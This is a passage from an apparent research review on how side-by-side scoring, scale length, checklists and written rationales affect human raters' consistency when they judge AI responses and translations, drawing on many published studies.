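Raters can also indicate a margin by scoring two responses side by side, with the difference between the scores as the margin. *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) used this format to evaluate software that extracts one sound, such as a dog's bark, from a recording. Listeners heard two extracted clips, scored each from 1 to 5, and said which they preferred.

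The team reports that different listeners agreed more in this format than when they only chose a clip or only gave scores. It measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives credit for near misses, but didn't publish the AC2 values. It also didn't report a repeat test, so the result doesn't show whether each listener was more consistent.

Adding the preference question also widened the average gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points. Listeners may have thought harder about the difference or adjusted their scores to fit the choice they were about to make.

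Scoring clips side by side made the confidence intervals for differences between models up to about 20% narrower than scoring them one at a time. The team estimates that this would cut the cost of reaching a given precision by about 30%. But side-by-side scoring took two minutes per item, while just choosing a clip took one. The team doesn't report whether scoring also gave narrower intervals than choices alone, so it is unclear whether the extra minute is worthwhile. A developer who only needs to know which clip raters prefer could spend that minute on a second comparison.

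The published description is also inconsistent about the protocol. Listeners supposedly always had to state a preference, but in the instructions the preference question follows equal scores and includes "Can't decide" as an answer. The results may apply only partly to AI responses, because listeners were judging how cleanly software had extracted a sound, which is a narrower question than which of two written answers is better.

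Translation research provides some evidence on how consistent individual raters are when scoring side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in machine translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by an average of 9.7 points if they saw one translation at a time, 14.1 with two on screen, 10.5 with three and 8.4 with four. Consistency therefore did not improve steadily as more translations were shown. Showing three at once cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. The translators could also change earlier scores, which may have made their repeat scores look more consistent.

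### How many points should a scale have?

A slider lets a rater choose a point between two categories when neither fits. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this makes people more consistent. Crowd workers rated the fluency of translations on either a five-point scale or a 100-point slider. Each batch of 100 sentences included ten exact repeats, placed 40 to 60 judgments after the originals.

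To compare the formats, the researchers divided the slider into equal bands:

| Format | Repeat agreement | Within-rater kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 60.4% | 0.505 |
| Slider, five bands | 59.7% | 0.496 |
| Slider, four bands | 64.6% | 0.528 |
| Slider, two bands | 85.2% | 0.704 |

The slider made almost no difference to within-rater consistency. On average, a worker's two scores for the same sentence were 14 points apart, so small differences on a slider mean little. The researchers' headline result is more favourable, with kappa reaching 0.647 for the slider, but it covers only the 13.1% of workers who passed a statistical screen. The screen compared how much a worker's scores changed on repeats with how far the worker marked down deliberately damaged sentences. Small changes on repeats helped a worker pass, so the screen would have raised repeat agreement even if the slider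 had no effect.

The screen raised kappa only slightly on the five-point scale, to 0.517. A slider may therefore be more useful for finding careful workers than for making each worker more careful. It also lets researchers adjust for people who score everything high or low.

Surveys suggest that very short scales are less reliable. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 129 people rated the service at a shop or restaurant twice, one to three weeks apart, on scales of different lengths. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 with two points, 0.91 with five, 0.94 with eight or nine, and 0.90 with 101. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes a survey of 1,996 hospital patients in which a five-point version of a health questionnaire was more repeatable than versions with two or three points.

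These results seem to conflict with the slider data, where two bands gave the highest agreement, because the two measure different things. A change from 7 to 8 counts as a failure under exact agreement but barely affects a correlation. Longer scales add many of these small changes but preserve more information about how good something is. On the five-point similarity scale in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, even two different raters were within one point of each other on 78% to 84% of pairs.

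The correlations for shops and restaurants are also much higher than we should expect for AI responses. People rated places they already knew, and some had chosen good ones and others bad ones. Large differences between the things being rated raise the correlation. Two competent AI responses are much closer in quality, so the same inconsistency in a rater's scores would lower the correlation more.

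Clear labels may matter as much as the number of points on a scale. MeasuringU's *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?* cites a 2004 study by Weng in which scales with a label on every option tended to be more reliable. Zouhar and colleagues replaced a plain 0–100 scale with one that had steps of five and a description of each score range. The average difference between a translator's repeated scores fell from 5.9 to 5.5 points, well within the margin of error. The difference between translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4, while the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. The new version also had clearer guidelines and a tutorial, so the steps and descriptions may not have caused the improvement.

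Sliders can also record preferences directly. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected continuous ratings of AI responses presented as text or speech. For speech, it recommends these ratings over two-way choices because researchers can correct for presentation order afterwards. Agreement between individual raters was poor, with an intraclass correlation (the share of variation that comes from the responses and not from the raters) of 0.241 for text and 0.312 for speech. Averaging nine people's ratings would raise these to about 0.74 and 0.80 but would take nine times as much rater time.

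## Do detailed rubrics make a rater more consistent?

People use the word "rubric" for several things. General guidelines list the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and tone, and leave the rater to combine them. Level descriptions define what a response must be like to earn each score on a scale. A checklist divides the task into yes-or-no questions, and the developer adds up the answers.

Teachers also distinguish holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which produce a score for each criterion. A checklist is an analytic rubric with only two answers per criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for AI judges, also allows graded criteria and unordered categories. Rao and Callison-Burch advise developers to measure each criterion's reliability instead of assuming that yes-or-no questions are reliable.

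### One response, judged overall and by checklist

Suppose a user asks an AI to write an email to their landlord about a broken heater. The email should be polite, stay under 100 words, mention that the heater broke on Monday, and ask for a repair date. The AI writes a polite, 80-word email that says the heater broke on Monday but doesn't ask for a repair date.

Suppose a rater scores the email from 1 to 5, and her score is 1 plus four times the share of requirements it meets. She weights each requirement by how much she thinks it matters. The email meets three of the four requirements and misses the one about the repair date. If all four matter equally, the share is 75% and she gives a 4. A week later, she decides the repair date was the main point of the email and gives it half the total weight. The share is now 50% and she gives a 3, although she noticed exactly the same things both times.

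General guidelines that only list the four requirements would not prevent this change, and descriptions of each score level might not either. In *INFOBENCH*, a test of how well AI models follow instructions, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) reserved a 4 for responses with slight errors or minor omissions and a 3 for those that lack critical details or contain inaccuracies. The rater would still have to decide whether the missing date was a minor omission or a critical detail.

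With a checklist, the developer fixes the weights in advance. The rater answers four questions:

1. Is the email polite?
2. Is it under 100 words?
3. Does it mention that the heater broke on Monday?
4. Does it ask for a repair date?

She answers yes, yes, yes and no in both weeks, so the email scores 75% both times. She may still change her mind about what matters, but that no longer affects the score. She is also less likely to overlook a requirement that has its own question. Smaller judgments may also be easier to repeat, since the translation judges were more consistent on short phrases than on whole sentences.

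One vague question can undo much of this benefit. Suppose the rater gives her usual answer 99% of the time on the last three questions but only 80% of the time on politeness, because she sometimes takes "polite" to mean "not rude" and sometimes "warm". By the repeat formula from the forced-choice model, she repeats each of the clear answers 98% of the time and the politeness answer 68% of the time, so she repeats all four only 64% of the time. A clearer question, such as whether the email contains "please" or "thank you", might be as repeatable as the others, which would raise that 64% to 92%, but it is a worse measure of politeness.

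Adding questions to a rubric makes a rater less likely to repeat every answer, but it can make the total score steadier. A rater who repeats each answer 95% of the time will repeat all the answers on a four-item checklist 81% of the time, and on a 14-item checklist 49% of the time. However, one changed answer moves the total score by 25 percentage points on the shorter checklist and 7 on the longer one, where some changes also cancel out. The score becomes steadier only if the answers vary independently. A rater who decides early on that a response is poor may judge every later item more harshly, which would shift the whole score.

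### Experiments with checklists and level descriptions

Qin and colleagues compared two ways of rating AI responses: level descriptions and a checklist. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, first by scoring them from 1 to 5 using the level descriptions, then by answering yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. For every pair of responses to the same instruction, the researchers worked out which response each expert's scores favoured, or whether they tied, and did the same with the share of questions answered yes. The table shows agreement between the experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

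| Instructions | Average questions per instruction in the full benchmark | Scores from 1 to 5 | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 2.7 | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard | 6.3 | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 4.5 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

This is a large gain, but the experiment probably overstates it. All three experts scored the responses first, so they already knew the responses when they started the checklist. The researchers chose this order to stop the checklist from influencing the scores. The experts also didn't repeat either task, so the results don't show whether each expert became more consistent.

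In Qin and colleagues' figures, the gain is larger on the easy instructions (0.30) than on the hard ones (0.19), although they describe it as particularly clear on the hard ones. This is surprising, because the easy set had vaguer requirements, such as whether a questionnaire would be "helpful" to hotel guests. The reason may be that short checklists produce more ties that everyone agrees on. If a checklist has only two or three requirements, two good responses can easily meet them all and tie. On a five-point scale, one expert might give the same two responses a 4 and a 5, while another might give them a 5 and a 4.

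The researchers also told experts to answer no if a response deviated even slightly from a requirement. If one of ten hotel reviews is two sentences long, the answer to "Is each review just one sentence long?" is no. Experts therefore don't have to decide how much deviation is acceptable, which probably makes their answers easier to repeat. However, a response with one long review gets the same answer as a response with ten.

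*VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of AI-made videos, similarly argues for yes-or-no criteria because raters can spot an obvious mismatch between sound and picture more reliably than they can decide whether a video is "slightly" or "moderately" coherent. Three people labelled 200 videos this way, and all three gave the same answer 67% of the time. When they split, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so any two raters agreed 78% of the time on average, which would be a kappa of 0.56 if yes and no were equally common. The study didn't test a graded scale for comparison, so it doesn't show that the yes-or-no format caused this level of agreement.

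Raters can still disagree often when a rubric describes each score level in detail. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), people scored AI responses in Korean from 1 to 5, using a rubric, specific criteria and a reference answer worth 5, after half an hour of training. Two people gave the same response the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. These figures also measure agreement between raters, and no group scored without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the rubric helped.

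The most relevant test of how level descriptions affect within-rater consistency is the one by Zouhar and colleagues described earlier. The descriptions and clearer guidelines brought different translators' scores closer together but hardly changed the gap between one translator's repeated scores. We would expect this if the descriptions mostly gave people a common standard without making each person's reading much steadier.

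### Evidence from essay marking

Markers have used rubrics on essays for much longer than on AI responses. *A review of rubric use in higher education* found that rubrics can lead different markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. Few researchers have asked markers to mark the same essay twice, so there is much less evidence on whether a rubric makes one marker consistent than on whether it helps different markers agree.

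Park and Yan (2019), in *An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale*, looked at both kinds of consistency. Nine certified raters marked 152 essays from an English placement test on a holistic scale. They later marked 200 essays using yes-or-no criteria developed from that scale, and 100 using both. Raters agreed with each other much more when they used the yes-or-no criteria, and each rater's own marks were also more consistent. Their interviews and the comments they made while marking suggested that the criteria had reduced their mental effort.

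However, Park and Yan measured each rater's consistency with a statistical model instead of a repeat test. The model estimates how good each essay is and how strict each rater is, then checks how well a rater's marks fit those estimates. An erratic rater will fit badly, but a steady rater who values something the others ignore may fit badly too. The raters also used the holistic scale first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The results probably apply best to AI responses that, like placement essays, all answer the same few prompts and can be judged by one set of criteria. AI prompts usually vary much more, so a developer needs either broad criteria or a new checklist for each prompt.

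The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (2020), drawing partly on a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, describes analytic rubrics as often more accurate for judging individual students and holistic rubrics as easier and cheaper for judging a large population. A similar rule may suit AI developers. Errors on single responses partly cancel out if developers only want to know which of two models is better on average, but individual judgments matter more if they want to train a reward model or find out what a response got wrong.

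### Marking errors before choosing

Raters can also use a rubric while comparing two responses. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this with professional translators. In two of the three formats, translators highlighted each error in a translation and recorded its type and severity. A formula then turned the errors into a score, much like a checklist of faults with fixed weights. In the third format, translators saw two translations side by side and said whether one was better or they were about the same, without marking errors.

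The same three translators judged each passage in all three formats. The table shows how much they agreed with each other on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Format | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time, with error marking | 0.235 | 0.218 |
| Two side by side, with error marking | 0.359 | 0.251 |
| Two side by side, without error marking | 0.240 | 0.238 |

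Translators saw both translations together in the bottom two rows, so comparing these rows isolates the effect of marking errors. Marking errors raised agreement by 0.12 for English–German but only 0.01 for Chinese–English. Song and colleagues suggest that marking makes the decision clearer, whereas translators who only choose have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads.

It is unclear why the gain was so much larger for German. The English–German passages averaged 72 English words and the Chinese–English ones 32, so marking may help more when there is more to remember. If so, it could be especially useful for long AI responses. But different translators worked on each language pair, and the English–German data had only 104 passages, so length may not explain the difference. The translators also had a source text to check against, which someone judging an AI's business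 advice does not.

Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, and agreement was slightly higher. So a developer with a fixed budget could collect about 50% more judgments, but wouldn't learn what was wrong with the losing translation. The comparison with the one-at-a-time format is less reliable than the comparison between the two side-by-side formats, because the researchers had collected the one-at-a-time judgments a year earlier and for a different purpose.

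### When the same rater uses the same criteria twice

Song and colleagues also measured something close to within-rater consistency. They checked whether a translator marked the same words in two translations of a passage that contained the same error. Translators who saw one translation at a time did this for 27% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When they saw the two translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%.

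The translators had the same detailed list of error types in both formats, so the list alone did not make them consistent. This is probably partly because a translator can overlook an error in one translation and notice it in the next. Seeing both at once makes it easier to find the error in both. Consistency was also higher for translations that the side-by-side format had not paired with each other, at 47% and 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' own standards for what counts as an error.

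*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) tested how consistently raters repeat their own judgments, using both overall ratings and specific criteria. Audio description is a spoken account of what is happening on screen, for viewers who are blind or have low vision. Two professional describers, one for Italian and one for German, judged descriptions written by people and by AI. They gave each description one to five stars and chose any error tags that applied from a list of 24. Each describer judged 90 of the descriptions twice.

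Overall ratings were quite repeatable, with a within-rater kappa of 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. Most error tags were much less repeatable. The table lists the tags that a describer used often enough for the researchers to report, except two Italian tags.

| Error tag | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| English-sounding wording | 0.66 | |
| Right people, wrong roles in the action | 0.63 | |
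| Wrong object | | 0.63 |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | 0.56 | |
| Wrong character | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Wrong action | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Missing name | 0.19 | |
| Contextual gap | | 0.04 |

The tag "contextual gap" marks a description that is confusing because information is missing. For example, one description has Paul and Lisa talking in front of a car, and the next has Paul closing the door and leaning back, but neither says that he got in. The published figures imply that the German describer gave this tag to eight descriptions in each round, but that only one description got it both times. The describer's raw agreement would still be 84%, because most descriptions didn't get the tag in either round.

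The test somewhat favored the overall rating, so it may not show that specific criteria make raters less consistent. The descriptions ranged from professional work to poor AI output, and such large differences in quality make overall ratings easier to repeat. Some tags also overlap. A describer may notice the same fault both times but call it "missing name" once and "bad character description" the next time, which changes the tags without changing the star rating.

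The describers also had to think of each tag themselves, because they marked only the errors they noticed. With a checklist, they would have to consider contextual gaps every time and would be less likely to overlook them, but they would still have to decide how much missing information counts as confusing. Since each language had only one describer, the results may also reflect two people's habits more than the tags.

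Rios and colleagues conclude that objective tags were more consistent than subjective ones. Grammar and English-sounding wording fit that pattern, but the "wrong character" tag doesn't. Whether a named character appears in a clip is largely a factual question, yet kappa for that tag was only about 0.3 in both languages. Factual criteria can be hard to apply consistently if raters have to search for the evidence. Raters would face a similar problem with an AI response that makes 20 factual claims.

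### Rewriting unclear items

An item can be unclear because it contains two questions. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" If a study identified the other factors that could explain its result but did not control for them, one reader may say yes and another no, and the same reader could answer differently on two occasions.

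To revise a 21-item checklist for assessing research papers, Van der Kuil and colleagues looked for items on which five AI models disagreed with a human expert. One item was whether a paper reported the number of cases in each group for all the statistical models it tested. The AI models often answered yes if the paper did this for only some of the statistical models, while the expert required all of them. The researchers split this item into one question about the final statistical model and another about all the statistical models. They also replaced vague terms with specific ones and removed follow-up questions that depended on an earlier answer.

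With the revised checklist, agreement among the expert and the five AI models on the same set of post-traumatic stress papers rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 to 0.60. But the researchers also deleted four troublesome items, including one on which the AI models matched the expert only about 10% of the time, so some of the gain came from removing difficult questions. The expert's ratings for these papers came from the old checklist and were matched to the new items, so nobody tested whether the revision made a human rater more consistent.

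Some questions have no clear answer however well a developer words them. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for browser games made by AI, people checked games against lists of requirements and marked 66 of 307, or 21.5%, as "indeterminate". An "indeterminate" option has much the same benefits and drawbacks as a tie option. If raters often choose it for one item, that suggests they need more information or the developer should rewrite the item.

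The same rubric edits can raise one AI judge's agreement with human scores and lower another's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges essay rubrics with added context and three example essays, and had them score each criterion separately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.452 with separate scoring alone to 0.554 with all the edits, while a Llama model's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

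Huynh and colleagues also reused the human judgments from INFOBENCH. GPT-4o's agreement with those judgments was 0.464 when it answered each checklist question separately, but only 0.167 when it answered them all together, because it then tended to answer yes to everything. They suspect confirmation bias, where an early impression affects later answers. People may have the same tendency, but the human raters used only the original rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether separating the questions would make people more consistent.

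### Agreement on what is easy to check

A rater's checklist answers can be consistent and still miss an important mistake. The heater email could pass all four checks while giving the landlord permission to enter at any time. No question covers that mistake, so the rater has nowhere to record it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists cover only what an instruction explicitly requests and leave out truthfulness and harm.

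Developers can make the problem worse if they choose items by how well raters agree on them, because they will tend to keep questions about word counts and headings and drop questions about reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar difference in agreement when two AI judges evaluated research reports against checklists averaging 14 items. The judges disagreed on about 28% of items involving critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about listing things or covering them in depth. Dropping the items on critical analysis would have raised agreement, but the checklists would have measured less of the research's quality.

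Human judgments also suggest that checklists and overall scores measure somewhat different things. Huynh and colleagues found that the INFOBENCH experts' overall scores and checklist results for the same responses had a Kendall's tau of only 0.534. Some of the mismatch must come from inconsistency, since the experts didn't agree closely with each other in either format. Weighting every checklist item equally probably explains some of the rest.

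The heater email shows how equal weighting can hide an important difference. Suppose Email A omits the request for a repair date, while Email B includes everything but runs to 104 words. Both meet three of the four requirements and score 75%, though most users would prefer Email B. If the repair date counts three times as much as each other item, A scores 50% and B scores 83%. Fixed weights keep the scoring consistent from week to week, but the developer has to choose them well, because every rater will repeat any mistake in them.

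A checklist may not be useful even if people write its items. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve AI judges' evaluations, and that items that made the results worse often overlapped with human-written ones. In JudgmentBench, which used human raters, scoring against a rubric also did worse than plain comparison.

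Detailed rubrics can also take so long to apply that developers collect fewer judgments. The INFOBENCH experts spent 24 hours on 250 responses, or nearly two minutes per expert for each response, at an estimated cost of $1,416. The hard instructions, which had more than twice as many questions, took twice as long as the easy ones. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, instructors scored the drafts against detailed criteria but did not score the final versions after the semester because doing so would have taken too long.

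A developer can reduce these problems by pairing a short checklist of explicit requirements with one question about overall quality. If a response passes every check but gets a low overall rating, the checklist may be missing something. Raters will probably answer the overall question less consistently than they would check a word count, but the question lets them report a serious problem the developer did not anticipate.

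## Does writing a rationale steady a judgment or unsettle it?

When raters write a rationale instead of following a developer's checklist, they decide for themselves what to look at, but they have to give a reason or a supporting excerpt for each judgment. This could make them more or less consistent.

Writing a rationale could help steady a judgment by reducing the time a rater saves by being careless. She can click on Response A at random in a second, but finding a sentence that justifies the click may take as long as judging the pair properly. Looking for that sentence also keeps her attention on the text.

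Writing a rationale could make a rater less consistent by pulling her towards whatever is easy to put into words. Suppose a user asks for a retirement speech for a friend. Response A is warm but includes a clumsy joke, and Response B is smooth but bland. When the rater only has to choose, she usually prefers A. On Monday she has to give a reason, thinks of the joke because it is the easiest fault to name, and picks B. On Friday she thinks of A's line about the friend's garden and picks A. Koriat and Adiv (2011) hold that people construct attitudes on the spot from the associations that come to mind, so some fluctuation is normal even when nobody is trying to change their opinion. Having to name one association could give it more influence than it would otherwise have.

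Writing a rationale can both steady and unsettle the same rater's judgments. Suppose a rater picks her favoured response 90% of the time when she pays attention, but clicks at random 20% of the time. If she judged the same pair twice, she would make the same choice 70% of the time. If having to give reasons stopped the random clicking, this would rise to 82%. But if the first reason she thought of also decided 30% of her choices, and favoured each response equally often, it would be only 66%. In this model, rationales help careless raters most and can make attentive ones less consistent.

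### Quoting the web page

In the best-known experiment on rationales, *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers how relevant a web page was to a search query, such as "dogs for adoption". Workers chose one of four labels, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their answer. If no text on the page supported it, they typed a fixed phrase instead, as they did about 10% of the time.

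The researchers used 700 pages and collected five judgments of each page in each version. They let anyone take part and didn't screen workers with test questions. Accuracy in the table means agreement with existing judgments from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search systems.

| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Between-rater kappa, relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Between-rater kappa, three levels of relevance | 0.36 | 0.59 |
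| One worker's accuracy, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| One worker's accuracy, three levels | 47% | 64% |
| Five workers' combined accuracy, relevant or not | 86% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the figures, so these large gains came purely from requiring workers to supply one.

These figures are hard to reconcile, though. If workers called about half of the pages relevant, a kappa of 0.61 means two workers agreed on about 80% of pages. Two people who are each right 65% of the time can agree that often only if both make the same mistake on about a quarter of pages. Yet combining five workers' answers gave 86% accuracy, which seems unlikely with so many shared mistakes. The direction of the gain is therefore more certain than its size.

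No worker judged the same page twice, so the experiment measured between-rater agreement and validity, not within-rater consistency. If excerpts worked by discouraging random answers, each worker probably became more consistent too. But McDonnell and colleagues also expected workers, who earned a fixed amount per page, to settle on one of the first plausible passages they found. If everyone bases their answer on the same passage, they will agree more with each other even if each person's own standard changes from week to week. Accuracy also rose, so workers weren't just making the same mistakes.

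The two versions may also have attracted different people. Both paid five cents per page, but the version with excerpts took newcomers longer, which gave workers who wanted quick money a reason to avoid it. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, acknowledge that equal pay could have affected the results. They checked whether experience explained the gain, using the 43% of the data that had not been lost. Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them. Among the rest, it was 61.5% without and 74.7% with. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, but careless workers in both groups could still have avoided the version with excerpts.

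### Using the excerpts to catch mistakes

An excerpt can reveal a slip that the label alone would not. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to the query about adopting dogs, but pasted in an excerpt saying the dogs listed there needed a new home. A second worker, who saw both the label and the excerpt, suggested the label was an accident. If the first worker chose the intended label on a repeat test, the slip would look like a change of mind.

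McDonnell and colleagues tested this kind of review with four reviewers per page. One worker's answer checked by one reviewer was 85% accurate, close to the 86% for five separate workers without excerpts. They also report that review fixed 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones. That implies 96% accuracy after review, which matches the accuracy of all four reviewers' combined verdict, so a developer who pays for one reviewer should expect lower accuracy.

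Reviewers agreed with each other more than workers in the other versions did, with a kappa of 0.85. But all the reviewers of a page had seen the same first answer and excerpt, which could have pushed them towards the same verdict. A developer who wants to know how consistent raters are should therefore collect each rater's judgment before showing them anyone else's.

The researchers also tried discarding judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts. This raised the combined accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%, but Kutlu and colleagues report that the same kind of filter reduced accuracy in their 2018 study. The filter would be risky with AI responses, because a rater whose excerpt differs from the others may be the only one who noticed a false statement.

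### How much longer does a rationale take?

Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds per page when they had to find an excerpt and 27 when they didn't, an increase of only 7%. But of the roughly 415 workers in each version, only about 33 (8%) completed the 20 tasks that counted as experience, though they supplied about half of the judgments. Workers sped up with practice in both versions, but more gradually when they had to find excerpts. A project that gives each rater only ten pairs would therefore collect mostly slow, early judgments.

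Other rationales have taken much longer. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko in which people labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words and phrases that supported the label. Highlighting doubled the time the task took. These labellers had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, whereas the web workers needed only one short passage. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the labellers, one of the researchers and two students, may also have been more thoughtful about what they marked.

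The effect of writing a rationale probably also depends on the type of question. A rater checking whether a page helps people adopt dogs has to find the relevant passage anyway, so the only extra work is copying it. But a rater who prefers one AI response because it is better organised may have no particular passage in mind, and would then have to look for one after deciding.

In the web experiment, asking for an excerpt would have been worthwhile even if it had doubled the time per judgment. Adding a second plain judgment per page hardly changed accuracy, so one judgment with an excerpt, at 80%, was still better than two without. This may not hold for raters who are already careful, because they make fewer careless mistakes for the excerpt to prevent.

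### Explaining choices between photographs

Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, come closer to measuring within-rater consistency. They asked students to choose the better of two versions of a photograph. Each photograph had 11 versions, ten with slight changes such as added blur or a different colour balance, and the students compared every pair. The researchers didn't repeat any pairs, but they counted each student's preference cycles, the less sensitive check described earlier.

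In the first experiment, 100 students judged one photograph while writing explanations and another without. Those who began without explanations produced significantly fewer cycles once they had to explain, but by then they had also had practice. Those who explained first showed no significant change when they stopped. Practice may have made up for losing the explanations, or explaining early may have taught them lasting habits.

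Two further experiments separated the effects of practice and explaining. One group explained every choice in both blocks, and another never did. The table gives the typical number of cycles per person, converted from the published averages of logarithms. Someone choosing at random would produce about 41 cycles.

| | Always explaining (62 students) | Never explaining (63 students) |
|---|---|---|
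| First photograph | 14 | 14 |
| Second photograph | 9 | 11 |

Only the group that explained improved significantly, and Leisti and Häkkinen conclude that explaining helps people learn to judge consistently. But that result doesn't establish that this group improved more than the other. Going by the published figures, the difference between the two improvements could easily be chance (p is about 0.4), so the experiments are better evidence that explaining did no harm than that it helped.

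The researchers also estimated how much each kind of defect affected people's choices. On the second photograph, students who didn't explain gave less weight to defects they considered less important, whereas those who explained kept paying attention to them. Leisti and Häkkinen suggest that explaining delays people from settling into a routine of looking for one familiar defect and ignoring the rest. If raters of AI responses behave the same way, explanations could stop them from judging every pair by length.

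The photographs differed in only four ways, all easy to name. In an earlier experiment, Leisti and Häkkinen found that explaining made preferences more stable only when people used their terms predictably, for instance by writing "grainy" whenever an image contained added noise. A developer could check whether raters use their terms predictably too. If a rater calls a response "too long" on Monday and praises the same response for being "thorough" on Friday, the developer can see from the reasons what changed, but couldn't from the two conflicting labels alone.

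### Having to justify an estimate

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, measured repeated judgments directly. People learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 practice estimates and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also had to justify 20 of its estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs four times each, without feedback or justifications.

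Justifying estimates of how poisonous bugs were had no detectable effect on how closely a person's repeated estimates matched. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the data were about 14 times as likely under no effect on consistency as under an effect. In the second, with 110 people and a simpler rule for how poisonous the bugs were, the ratio was about five. Justification didn't improve accuracy either. It made people slightly less confident, but only in the estimates they had just justified.

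The result is weak evidence about rationales that raters write with every judgment. People justified only 8% of their practice estimates, and they couldn't know in advance which ones. They wrote nothing during the repeated judgments, so the experiment tested whether occasional explaining has a lasting effect. The result is also a warning to developers who ask for a reason on one pair in twelve and hope that raters will be more careful on the other eleven. Many of the justifications were superficial, and people who wrote better ones weren't more accurate.

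Hoffmann and colleagues cite two older studies by Ashton (1990 and 1992) as evidence that stating reasons can make judgments more accurate, even without social pressure. The proposed explanation is that people who state their reasons settle on a rule sooner and apply it more consistently. Leisti and Häkkinen cite Hagafors and Brehmer (1983) among studies in which reasoning helped with unfamiliar tasks but stopped helping once the task became routine. Hagafors and Brehmer's explanation was that people who have to justify a judgment form explicit hypotheses, which they can test on later judgments.

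Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about some of the evidence that justifying one's reasoning improves judgment. Many experiments compared people who had to justify their reasoning with people who had to answer for their results. Pressure over results may make judgments worse, so justifying one's reasoning could look helpful even if it had no effect. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a comparison group that didn't have to justify anything, the advantage disappeared.

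### Judgments of taste

These estimation tasks all had a correct answer. When people judge what they like, thinking about their reasons can make them less consistent. In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, 1996), people rated how much they liked different faces. One experiment used 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, such as nose shape, and the other used 60 college yearbook photographs. Half of the participants had to think about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and found that thinking about reasons made the weights more variable and less consistent.

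We would expect this pattern if people focused on a different feature each time. Someone who likes two faces as a whole may cite the eyes for one and the nose for the other, and adjust each rating to fit the reason. The participants didn't have to write their reasons down, but doing so would presumably also draw their attention to features that are easy to name.

Leisti (2019), in *From Qualia to Quality Ratings*, explains how reasons can replace an impression instead of describing it. Citing Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), Leisti notes that people can tell good art from bad almost instantly. If they have to explain the judgment, they may describe what their culture considers good art, because they have no access to the process that produced their reaction. Leisti also cites Wilson and Schooler (1991) for the concern that questions about particular qualities can distract people from the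 ones they care about. That would make the ratings less valid. A rater who always gives "clear and well structured" as her reason could even become more consistent while reporting less of what she prefers.

Raters of AI responses make both kinds of judgment. If a response gives a date for the Moon landing, the date is either right or wrong, and a rater can quote the sentence that shows which. Judging whether a poem is moving is closer to liking a face. For most prompts, raters have to weigh things they can easily name, such as a factual error, against a general impression that they can't.

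Experience may also matter. Leisti and Häkkinen adapt a model by Dijkstra, Pligt and Kleef (2013) that predicts how having to explain a judgment affects different people:

| | Can put the criteria into words | Can't put the criteria into words |
|---|---|---|
| Much experience of the task | No effect | Harm |
| Little experience of the task | Benefit | No effect |

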